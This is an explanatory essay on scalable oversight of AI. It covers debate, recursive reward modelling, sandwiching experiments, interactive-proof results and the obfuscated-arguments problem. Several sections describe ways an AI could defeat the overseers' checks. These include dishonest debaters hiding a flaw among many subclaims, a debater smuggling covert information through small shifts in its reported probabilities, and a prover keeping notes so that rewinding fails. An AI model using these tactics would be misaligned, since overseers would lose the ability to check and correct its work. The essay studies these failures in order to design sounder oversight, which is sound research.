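# Scalable oversight of AI that is faster, more numerous, or reasons beyond human understanding

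## Speed, quantity and quality: three ways AI can exceed its overseers

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better at the work than their overseers. An overseer is whoever has to judge the work, whether a person, a team, or a weaker model that people already trust. Developers steer today's models largely by having people rate or compare outputs, then training the models towards the outputs those people preferred. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, want supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, even where a model knows things its overseers do not or is trying to mislead them.

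An AI system can exceed its overseers in speed, quantity or quality. Suppose a bank's engineers must approve every change to its payment software, and a typical large change has 20,000 lines and takes a skilled engineer 100 working days to write and ten to review. An AI system that works 100 times faster than the engineer finishes one such change a day, so the bank needs ten reviewers to keep up. If 1,000 copies of a system work at human speed instead, they finish an average of ten changes a day. The bank then needs 100 reviewers, who must also check whether the changes interfere with one another. A third system takes the usual 100 days to produce a single change, which passes every test but relies on an idea that no engineer understands. Hiring more reviewers would not help the bank predict what the software will do in cases the tests don't cover.

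Real code is harder to judge than this arithmetic suggests. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) looks at users who describe the software they want in plain language and leave a model to build it. According to the paper, reviewing a large codebase takes expertise, and ordinary bugs are easily confused with the more important failure of building a program the user didn't intend.

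### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the same distinctions in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's reading guide to the chapter, summarizes them. A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example, which Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is an emulated human brain running at 10,000 times biological speed. It would read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four hours at that speed are equivalent to about four and a half years of round-the-clock work.

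A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of anything that exists now. Adding members or organising them better improves it. Firms and academic fields are smaller-scale examples of collective intelligence. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind, and the quality of its thinking is vastly better. No example exists, so Bostrom argues by analogy. Chimpanzees would still lack language if they thought faster or lived in larger groups. Some people with otherwise normal minds cannot recognise a simple tune, and all humans may similarly lack other talents.

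Grace compares the three forms of superintelligence to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better ones. On a single task, an AI can correspondingly have a speed advantage, a quantity advantage or a qualitative advantage. Having one of these advantages requires much less than superintelligence. A chess program, for example, can have a qualitative advantage over every grandmaster and be useless at anything else. One form of superintelligence might also turn into another, since Bostrom allows that a collective might become so tightly integrated that it amounts to a single smarter mind.

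Bostrom distinguishes the *direct reach* of each form, which is what it can do itself, from its *indirect reach*, which includes what it could do with systems it eventually builds. Speed is best for long series of steps that must be done in order. Numbers are best for work that splits into parts which different workers can pursue in parallel and check independently. Quality matters most for problems whose parts depend on one another so heavily that nobody can verify them piece by piece. All three forms have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the technology to build the others. A speed gap can therefore lead to a quality gap. If a fast system of ordinary insight uses its extra years of thought to design a successor, that successor may have a qualitative advantage, and overseers who prepared only for a backlog will then face work they cannot understand.

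Speed and numbers are not interchangeable. Grace lists three disadvantages of using a group instead of one fast individual: the group has to divide the task into parallel parts, its members have to communicate, and each piece of work takes longer than it would take a comparably fast individual. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups bring varied knowledge, but Grace replies that one fast system could also try varied approaches, one after another.

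Her comparison is about the system under oversight, but it applies more strongly to the people overseeing it. Nobody can run a human reviewer at 100 times normal speed, so the bank can keep up with a fast system only by assembling a crowd of reviewers, with all the drawbacks of a crowd. One reader of Grace's guide, PhilGoetz, doubted that crowds of experts scale at all. By his count from four lists of major advances, significant discoveries per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed a field's limited capacity to notice and absorb what its members produce. Other readers replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and the counts don't show which explanation is right. If PhilGoetz is even partly right, the hundredth reviewer adds much less than the first.

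### Would enough people with enough time get it right?

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo defines a *t-AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) as a system that outperforms most human experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert gets time *t* per task. A one-second AGI has to beat the experts at recognising objects in pictures and answering trivia. A one-hour AGI has to beat them at exams and most white-collar tasks, a one-day AGI at reviewing scientific papers or developing new apps, and a one-month AGI at writing something as large as an operating system. To cover systems beyond any individual, Ngo also defines a *(t,n)-AGI*, which outperforms any group of *n* people working together on a task for time *t*. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (one year, eight billion)-AGI.

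This measure counts only the humans' time. Ngo deliberately leaves open how long the AI takes and how many copies of it run, so the measure doesn't directly capture the AI's speed. It also compares how well people and machines do the task, whereas an overseer only has to judge the result, which can be far easier. For example, anyone can check a filled-in crossword against the solution in a minute.

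With that one change, the measure becomes a test for overseers. The test is whether some number *n* of competent people, given some time *t*, would reach the right verdict on a piece of the system's work. If they would, the gap is one of speed or quantity, because people could reach the verdict but the overseers are short of time or staff. If no *n* and *t* would be enough, the system has a qualitative advantage.

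A speed or quantity gap may still be impossible to close in practice, since no bank can hire eight billion reviewers for a year. But the bank can pick one change in ten at random, review it properly, and learn something about the other nine. Sampling doesn't help with a qualitative gap like the third system's, because reviewers can't understand a sample of that work any better than the whole.

The result of the test depends on whether large problems can be split into small ones, and Ngo and Bostrom disagree about how often they can. Ngo thinks that even projects that take humans far longer than a year, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, can almost always be split into subtasks that don't require full knowledge of the whole. If so, large enough teams can follow nearly anything. Bostrom expects that some problems can't be split this way and may require concepts too deep or too complicated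 for people to discover or use. He admits that nobody can clearly say what all these problems are, but tentatively guesses that they include some artistic, strategic and scientific work.

The boundary between speed and quality also depends on how much time people are given. Bostrom points out in a note that an average person with unlimited paper and time could carry out by hand any computation a machine can perform. With no limit on *t*, then, every gap would count as one of speed. That would be a mistake, because a clerk who executes a program step by step need not know why its output is correct. But people can also gain understanding with time. One commenter on Ngo's post imagines a tinkerer who spends weeks taking apart a machine unlike anything on the internet and can then answer questions about it in a second. Another objects that learning higher mathematics or surgery from scratch takes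 people more than a year. A usable test should allow time to study the work and learn whatever the field can already teach, but not the generations the field might need to invent a missing concept.

Speed can also look like quality from the outside. A program that searches through candidate designs 10,000 times faster than its rivals will find designs they would never have reached before the deadline, and its users will just see better designs. Whether a gap is qualitative can also depend on the overseer. A bank's engineers may be unable to follow a tax lawyer's reasoning that another tax lawyer would find routine. This is why the test is defined in terms of competent people, and why it matters a great deal who the reviewer is.

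### Debate, recursive reward modelling and AI-assisted review

Overseers who cannot keep up can use AI to help them. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope that debate will provide good training signals for systems more capable than their supervisors. Debate reduces how much the judge has to check. If one debater says the bank's change is safe and the other says it loses a payment when two transfers arrive together, the judge need only look at the lines of code that handle that case. Complexity theorists have proved idealised versions of this result. The drawback is that one debater is always under pressure to make the best possible case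 for a false answer. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge has to question it without an opponent's help.

*Recursive reward modelling*, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, reduces the expertise that human raters need. A reward model learns to predict human ratings and then replaces the raters during training. The recursive version begins by training assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided. Those assistants help people judge harder tasks, and the new ratings train the next system. At the bank, a first assistant might learn to check single functions and a later one whole modules, until an ordinary engineer with their help could rate work that once needed a specialist. The scheme relies on Ngo's assumption that big tasks break into small ones. It also passes mistakes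 on to later rounds, because each round uses assistants from the round before.

*AI-assisted review* is less structured than either, since it doesn't need an opponent or successive rounds of training. Models search, summarise or criticise another system's output, and a human reviewer decides. This mainly saves reading time. A model that goes through the bank's 20,000 lines and flags 40 cuts the reading 500-fold, but the reviewer will not see anything the model failed to flag.

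### Sandwiching

To find out whether such a scheme works, researchers need someone who knows the right answer, but nobody does when the system is superior to its overseers. *Sandwiching*, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using a task on which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than specialists. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from the specialists or anything the specialists have written. The specialists then mark the result. The scheme has succeeded if the non-experts do about as well as specialists would have done in their place.

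Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with a chatbot that made frequent mistakes. Participants could question it however they liked, a basic form of AI-assisted review. One group had a five-minute limit for answering multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Their disadvantage was almost purely one of speed, since they would have had little trouble with half an hour. The other group answered exam questions that often required specialist knowledge, so extra time would have helped them much less. Existing answer keys were used in place of experts.

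| Accuracy, four participants voting together | Timed reading | Specialist exams |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 50% | 66% |
| With the chatbot | 86% | 78% |
| Published estimate for expert or untimed teams | 94% | 90% |

Help from the chatbot closed about four fifths of the gap to the reference score on the reading task and half the gap on the exams. The comparison is only suggestive, because each task had four participants and the reference score for the exams is a guess. The participants' notes offer a reason for the difference. Readers asked the chatbot for a quotation and then looked it up in the story, so a wrong answer was easy to catch. The exam group had no text to check, so they cross-examined the chatbot, restarting the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. They sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. When the exam group's combined vote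 reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

The researchers also left out one participant from each group. Without help, one had scored 84% on the exams, while the others averaged 57%. The other had scored 89% on the timed stories, while the rest averaged 49%. This second participant apparently read so fast that five minutes was enough, which removed the speed gap. Excluding the two preserved the sandwiching design, but Bowman and colleagues concede that it also made it harder to detect cases where the help does no good.

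Sandwiching has an inherent limit. It relies on experts who can recognise the right answer, so it can only test gaps that some human can close. It can show that a scheme makes up for participants' lack of time, or of knowledge that other people have. Bowman and colleagues hope that if a scheme keeps succeeding at the first attempt, on many tasks and with ever stronger models, people will trust it enough to continue without the experts. Trusting it with the bank's third system, whose design no engineer understands, would mean extrapolating from tasks that experts could check.

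## Debate and interactive proofs: what a slow judge can verify

Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied how a weak checker, called the *verifier*, can get reliable answers from a powerful but untrusted source, called the *prover*. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applied this theory to AI oversight. In a debate, two AI systems are the provers and a human judge is the verifier.

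### P, NP and PSPACE

A problem belongs to the class *P* if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Sorting a list is in P. *NP* contains the problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Finding a workable school timetable can take a very long search, but it is quick to check that a finished one never puts a teacher in two rooms at once. *PSPACE* contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the program runs for exponentially many steps, such as 2^n for a question of length n. Working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play is in PSPACE, because a program can explore the possible games one at a time and remember only the current one. PSPACE contains NP, which contains P, and most researchers believe that each class is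 strictly larger than the one inside it.

Irving and colleagues analyze debate by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time program H that accepts or rejects. A judge working alone can settle the problems in P. If an AI system may submit an argument x for the judge to check, the judge can settle the problems in NP. If a second system may then reply with an objection y, the first system wins if it has an argument that the judge accepts whatever the objection (in symbols, ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) for a question q). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets the judge settle harder problems. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE.

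Debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, a result summarized as DEBATE = PSPACE. A textbook theorem turns any PSPACE problem into a formula of alternating "there is" and "for every", which describes a game between two players. Debate cannot go beyond PSPACE because a program with polynomial memory could search through all the possible debates one by one.

The full reason for an answer may be a huge tree of arguments, objections and replies, but a debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with two debaters arguing over where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the summer temperatures. If both debaters play optimally, leaving these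 out is safe, because a debater with a stronger point would have made it.

Real systems do not play optimally. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies and base their case for debate on a further claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say experiments are needed to find out whether this claim holds for a given kind of question.

### Halving a two-year computation

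Irving and colleagues use a halving protocol to count prime numbers and check long simulations. The protocol also shows how the judge saves time. Suppose the bank from the previous section runs a batch of 2^20 (a little over a million) operations on its accounts overnight. A clerk who can check one operation a minute would need 728 days without a break to check them all.

Alice reports the closing balances, and Bob disputes them. Alice must then report the balances at the halfway point, after 524,288 operations. If Bob accepts those, the dispute moves to the second half, and if not, to the first. Either way, the debaters now agree about the balances at the start of a stretch half as long and disagree about the balances at its end. They repeat this with the balances at the midpoint of that stretch. Ten rounds narrow the dispute to 1,024 operations, and twenty narrow it to one. The clerk carries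 out that operation, compares the result with Alice's figure and declares a winner.

An honest Alice wins whatever Bob does, because every figure she gives is true and checking the last operation will confirm it. If Alice is dishonest and Bob is competent, she has to defend a false figure at every stage and ends up with a false result for a single operation. The clerk spends a minute checking that operation, plus the time it takes to follow twenty short exchanges.

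Suppose the system becomes 1,024 times faster and performs 2^30 operations in a night. Checking them all would take one clerk about 2,000 years, but the debate needs only 30 rounds instead of 20. Adding copies has the same effect. If 1,024 copies each perform 2^20 operations towards one combined total, the debate takes ten rounds to find the copy whose contribution is in dispute and twenty more to find the operation. In general, multiplying the work by k adds about log₂ k rounds. If the copies do unrelated jobs, Bob can still refute the claim that all the jobs are correct by exposing one error, but finding fifty separate errors may take fifty debates.

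Only the judge saves work. Bob must also carry out the full batch to know which half contains the error. The balances have to be short enough to report. The clerk must also be able to judge the last operation, and a debater's qualitative advantage over the clerk can remain even in that single step. If the operation applies a pricing rule built on an idea that nobody at the bank understands, the clerk knows exactly where the debaters disagree but still can't tell who is right.

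The judge may not even need to follow the rounds. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. In their protocol, Alice writes out the result of every step of the computation, and Bob names one step whose result does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit (a computation built from simple logical operations, or gates) with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. With 2^20 gates, the maximum is 23 bits: 20 for the location Bob names, one for Alice's claimed result there, and two for the inputs. With 2^30 gates, it is 33 bits.

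They also prove that, for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. No protocol can do fundamentally better when the answer depends on every part of the question. The result limits the number of bits but not the time a person needs to judge each one, which might be anywhere from a minute to a month.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

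Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a neural network, saw only the four or six pixels they revealed. The judge had learned to recognise digits from the same number of randomly chosen inked pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing an inked pixel, which they could not falsify, and the judge then picked whichever of the two digits looked likelier. A search program, rather than a trained network, chose each of the debaters' moves after simulating 10,000 continuations.

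| Judge's accuracy | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar may change its story | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar must name its digit at the start | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The judge's choice between two digits instead of ten does not by itself explain the high figures in the last row, because the researchers played out all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. Making the liar commit to a digit raised the figures by 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and 25.5 with four, because a liar who can adapt has many more false answers available, and a few pixels cannot rule them all out.

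Most of the lies that succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could show only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

The experiment models an information gap, since anyone shown the whole image could read the digit. Systems that reason better than people were hard to come by in 2018, so Irving and colleagues used a debater who knows more than the judge instead of one who thinks better. The result therefore provides little evidence about a judge who can see everything and still cannot follow the reasoning.

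### Human judgement as an oracle

The 2018 theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, so an honest debater might need exponentially many steps to find the right reply, which no real system can perform. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time and still wins against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The debate is *doubly efficient* because the judge is efficient too, using far less computation than the honest debater.

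They also give human judgement a formal role as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without showing how it reaches the answers. Their motivating example is a long legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions and only a person can say whether a passage is right. During training, the debaters predict what a person would answer, while the judge's questions go to actual raters. The number of oracle questions the judge asks is therefore the number of human judgements each debate requires.

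The strongest version allows *cross-examination*, where the parties may question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that part. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T. The judge's work grows as l log T, where l is the length of one oracle question. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows, so people would read the same number of sentences of the contract whether it ran to ten pages or ten thousand.

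The halving protocol breaks down when steps involve chance, as they do when human raters disagree. Irving and colleagues had noticed that a dishonest debater could choose the outcome of each random step so that every step looked plausible but the end result was very unlikely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by having the debaters produce the random numbers jointly. Each debater contributes a number between 0 and 1, and they keep the fractional part of the sum, which neither can control.

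The paper gives the example of a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. A debater leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If the opponent objects, human raters judge the study, and the first debater wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

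With raters like these, the number of human judgements grows as K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to changes in the raters' opinions. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the final output shifts by at most K times that amount. For a fixed K the number of judgements doesn't depend on T, but it can still be large. With K = 1, the protocol as written has the judge test a probability to within 1/600, and its formula gives about 20 million samples. Its constants may be far from the best possible, but by ordinary sampling theory a rough estimate at that precision still takes some 90,000 answers, so a practical version would need a looser tolerance. The protocol guarantees only that the honest side wins at least three times in five, so greater confidence requires repeating the debate.

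The main limitation, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues state, is that the debaters must produce a transcript that people could have verified by reading all of it carefully. This is close to the previous section's test of whether some number of competent people, given some amount of time, would reach the right verdict. The theorems therefore assume that the gap between the AI and its human judges is one of speed or quantity. A very capable system might also carry out computations that take only polynomial time but have no transcript a person could check. The paper leaves open whether debate can be made to work for such computations.

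### Why the proofs must hold for any oracle

A judge may not seem to need two debaters. Adi Shamir's "IP = PSPACE" showed that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem. The verifier rewrites the question as an equation between polynomials, turning "and" into multiplication, for example, and asks the prover about the polynomials at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so the verifier almost always catches a false claim.

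This method needs a formula for every part of the computation, and nobody has a formula for a human rater. Suppose 1 stands for a comma at a certain place in the contract and 0 for no comma. Raters can judge both versions, but the method may also require their verdict at the value 17, which doesn't correspond to any contract.

A proof *relativises* if it still works when all the parties can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Shamir's proof does not relativise, and his result is false with a random oracle. The debate theorem relativises because the game is the same whether the judge's rule is pure logic or includes consulting a rater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute considers this property necessary for any interactive proof to be relevant to AI safety.

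The condition is deliberately strict. Human judgement surely has more pattern than random answers do, but using that pattern in a proof would require an exact description of it. Chen and colleagues show that when the oracle is structured as a low-degree polynomial, the verifier needs to ask it only one question. The application they suggest is a database such as the web, not a panel of raters.

### Removing the honest opponent

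In a debate, whichever debater is telling the truth is a powerful ally to the judge. Chen and colleagues object that this requires two equally capable systems with proper incentives to debate, and that one of them must be truthful. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) add in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the models can be trusted.

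No single-prover scheme can replace debate in general. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that some computations with an oracle have no efficient single-prover check. Suppose a computation makes 2^20 yes-or-no queries to an oracle that answers at random, then reports whether the number of yeses is even. A dishonest prover can reverse the result by misreporting one answer. The other answers give no clue to which one is false, so the verifier can only check answers one at a time, and checking a thousand at random would catch the lie about once in a thousand attempts. In a debate, the opponent would name the false answer.

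Chen and colleagues show that single-prover checking still works for less fragile computations. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To defend a false output, a prover must then falsify more than that fraction of the answers, which spot checks can find. If ε is one tenth, fifty random checks miss every false answer only about once in 200 attempts.

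The hard part of the proof is handling questions that depend on earlier answers. The verifier has to know that the prover asked the right questions and did not make up its earlier answers to suit the checks. In the version without cryptography, the prover therefore sends short checksums of its questions and answers at the start.

Chen and colleagues argue that it is natural to require robustness, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistaken answer would overturn is not worth much. Where a task is fragile, they suggest rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority view.

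That remedy doesn't help with the contract, which is their own leading example. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if every clause is sound. Whether eleven people or a hundred are asked about each clause, a prover hiding one bad clause has to falsify only a bare majority of the answers about that clause, or roughly one answer in 2,000 overall. To catch this by sampling, the verifier would need to check several thousand answers, which is more work than asking one person about each clause. Robustness suits conclusions that rest on many judgements together, such as whether a body of studies supports a claim, but not work that a single flaw can ruin, such as payment software.

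### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues improve on these protocols by using a power that overseers have over AI systems but rarely over people. A verifier who controls the machine a model runs on can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask something else. The model has no memory of the first question, so its second answer cannot depend on it.

The prover first works out a claimed answer to every oracle question, along with a record of the whole computation. It encodes these with an error-correcting code, which spreads each piece of information over many places so that the verifier can recover it from a few. The prover never sends this long string. To read a symbol, the verifier rewinds the prover to the moment the string was complete and asks for that symbol. This commits the prover to the string as if it had handed over a written copy. The verifier checks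 that the computation is consistent and asks the real oracle a sample of the questions.

The bounds below are for robust computations and omit logarithmic factors, except in Guan and colleagues' count of rounds. Here n and m are the lengths of the input and output, S is the number of gates, ℓ is the number of oracle questions, and D is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. The oracle questions fall into d layers, each depending only on earlier ones.

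| | Chen and colleagues, no cryptography | Chen and colleagues, with cryptography | Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle questions | d/ε | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Verifier's running time | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | n + 1/ε | n + m + 1/ε |
| Rounds | dD | constant | log(n + m + S) |
| Holds against | any prover | provers with limited computing power | any prover the verifier can fully rewind |

The rewinding verifier also has to read the description of the circuit once in advance, but it can reuse that work for every new input. The basic protocol accepts a cheating prover at most a third of the time. Repeating it reduces this error to 2^−σ, with work that grows in proportion to σ. The honest prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation, whereas Chen and colleagues guarantee only that it is polynomial.

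Doing without cryptography matters more than it did a year ago, because cryptographic proofs rest on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard, and AI systems have begun to attack such assumptions. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof, generated by its models, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). Many estimates of how hard computing problems are rely on that hypothesis. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that disproving it does not show that P equals NP. But Guan and colleagues cite the disproof, along with a new attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that builds on it, as a reason to doubt that oversight should depend on such assumptions.

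They tested the protocol on circuits with between 2^8 and 2^26 oracle gates, each of which queries the oracle once. The oracle was a digit classifier like the one that judged the 2018 debates, with the same 59.4% accuracy on six random pixels. Each circuit ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and computed whether a majority of its answers favoured a given digit. The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries, and the median stayed between 74 and 80 at every circuit size. At 2^26 (67 million) gates, running the whole circuit would take 840,000 times as many queries.

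The figure of 76 follows from the sampling argument. Changing about 31% of the answers left the median circuit's output the same. The researchers wanted less than one chance in 2^41 that the sample would miss all the false answers, and 0.69 to the 77th power is just below that. The figure does not depend on the circuit's size. The verifier's running time grew slowly with size, and at around seven million gates it became shorter than the time needed to evaluate the circuit directly. On the larger circuits, the prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

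These circuits were an easy test. The researchers selected 50 images whose smallest circuits were at least 12.5% robust. They also concede that, for a plain majority vote, the verifier could have estimated the result without a prover by sampling about as many views. These circuits neither processed the answers further nor used them to choose the next questions, which is when the protocol becomes necessary.

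The guarantee fails if the prover has any storage that the verifier does not rewind. A model that can write to a file, or pass a note to another copy of itself, can record which questions the verifier asked before the rewind and adjust its later answers. Rewinding therefore suits a model isolated on one machine far better than an agent that has internet access and works with others, as many useful systems do. A snapshot also has to include the model's source of random numbers. The analysis does not count the work of saving and restoring, but each restore of a real model requires copying its state.

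Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, offer a different approach that requires neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation. The oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer, so the verifier can confirm that an answer is genuine without asking again. This works well for a database or a laboratory instrument. It saves much less when the oracle is human judgement, because a person has to give and sign every answer the computation uses, whereas in doubly-efficient debate the AI systems predict most of those answers.

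### What the theorems take for granted

These theorems limit how many steps, rounds, bits or questions the verifier has to deal with, but not how hard any one question may be. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow their disagreement to a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". Without knowing these terms, the judge may still see that the conclusion follows from the premises, just as anyone can see that if all blorps are green and this is a blorp, then it is green.

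Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they doubt that it generalises. The judge can check the inference because its form is valid whatever the words mean. Much human reasoning depends on concepts that nobody knows how to formalise, so the judge has no such form to check.

In the theorems, the oracle's answers are also correct by definition. Robustness protects somewhat against scattered human errors, because a robust output stays the same when a small enough share of the answers are wrong. But if most raters share a misconception, robustness doesn't help, and even a perfectly run protocol would deliver, with high confidence, whatever follows from that misconception. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work with an oracle that is wrong on some subset of questions.

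A judge can reach the right verdict in a debate and still come away with other beliefs that the debater chose. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study how a debater may do this when it has several winning arguments to choose from. In the protocol for inconsistent raters, a debater can shift each probability it reports by an amount too small to lose the debate. These shifts can carry information about an unrelated matter, and the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues reduce the effect by checking for small errors that persist over many rounds, which requires extra work from the verifier.

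*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) says that debate would need, among other things, good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments before it could train a superintelligent system towards the right goals. Obfuscated arguments are long false arguments whose flaw even an honest debater cannot find. The halving protocol avoids this problem only by assuming that Bob always knows which half contains the error.

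## Obfuscated arguments: when neither debater can find the flaw

In 2019 a team at OpenAI found out what happens when Bob doesn't know which half contains the error. They were testing debate with people standing in for powerful AI systems. In the set-up that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, two debaters who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not. One defended the right answer honestly, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means that worked. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and pick a winner, and the team wanted the right verdict more than 90% of the time.

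The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same. The judges had a skill gap, meaning they could read the whole question but could not reason about it as well as the debaters.

### Debates about icebergs

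Free-form debates failed even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. The team therefore had each debater make a few short claims. The opponent then objected, and the next round dealt with a single disputed claim.

Dishonest debaters then turned to ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg "its displacement increases", so water spills over the side of the tub. The debater switched between two meanings of "the iceberg", using whichever was not under attack. If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase.

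Cross-examination dealt with this well, at least in the cases the team worked through. The honest debater asks a copy of the opponent, made before the attack began, what "the iceberg" refers to. Either answer makes one of the two steps false, and the honest debater attacks that step. Since people can't be copied, the team devised substitutes, such as asking a team-mate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

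Another kind of dishonest argument survived cross-examination. Beth Barnes was playing both sides of a question about whether water squirts further from one pipe than from another. She was confident that, without friction, the two jets had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, reached the opposite answer through plausible steps. Barnes was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but could not say where. Cross-examination makes a debater commit to one version of an argument, but this helps only an opponent who can tell which part of that version is false.

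Barnes and Christiano named this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update* (December 2020) and described how a dishonest debater can produce it. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies their answer, then defend each of these claims the same way.

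The method is easiest to see in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, a dishonest debater can choose a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, then assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can split each of them again in the same way, using a new statement each time. After seven rounds of splitting there are 128 statements, of which exactly one is false, and even the debater doesn't know which.

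Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. The set of questions was small, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many easier tricks.

### One false step in a hundred

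Suppose Alice claims that a change to the bank's payment software is safe, and supports this with 100 subclaims that must all be true. Bob has seen many similar changes go wrong and correctly believes that this one is unsafe. Exactly one subclaim is false, but he has no idea which, so each looks 99% likely to be true.

If Bob could point to subclaim 63, the clerk could check it and settle the debate. Since he can't, the clerk has to check subclaims at random, and a single check has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. The clerk needs 50 checks for an even chance of finding it and 90 to reach the OpenAI team's target. Repeatedly halving the set of subclaims doesn't help. It takes only seven rounds to narrow 100 subclaims to one, but Bob has to guess which half contains the flaw in every round, so he ends up at the false subclaim in about one in 100 debates. In the overnight batch of 2^20 operations,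 he would have to guess right twenty times in a row, a chance of about one in a million.

Now suppose the change is safe and Alice is honest. Bob can still say that some step must be wrong but he can't tell which. The clerk sees almost the same debate as before, except that a randomly checked step is now always true instead of true 99 times in 100. A clerk who sides with Alice whenever Bob fails to identify a flaw will approve unsafe changes, and a clerk who sides with Bob will reject safe ones. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for their physics problems also grew long, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side.

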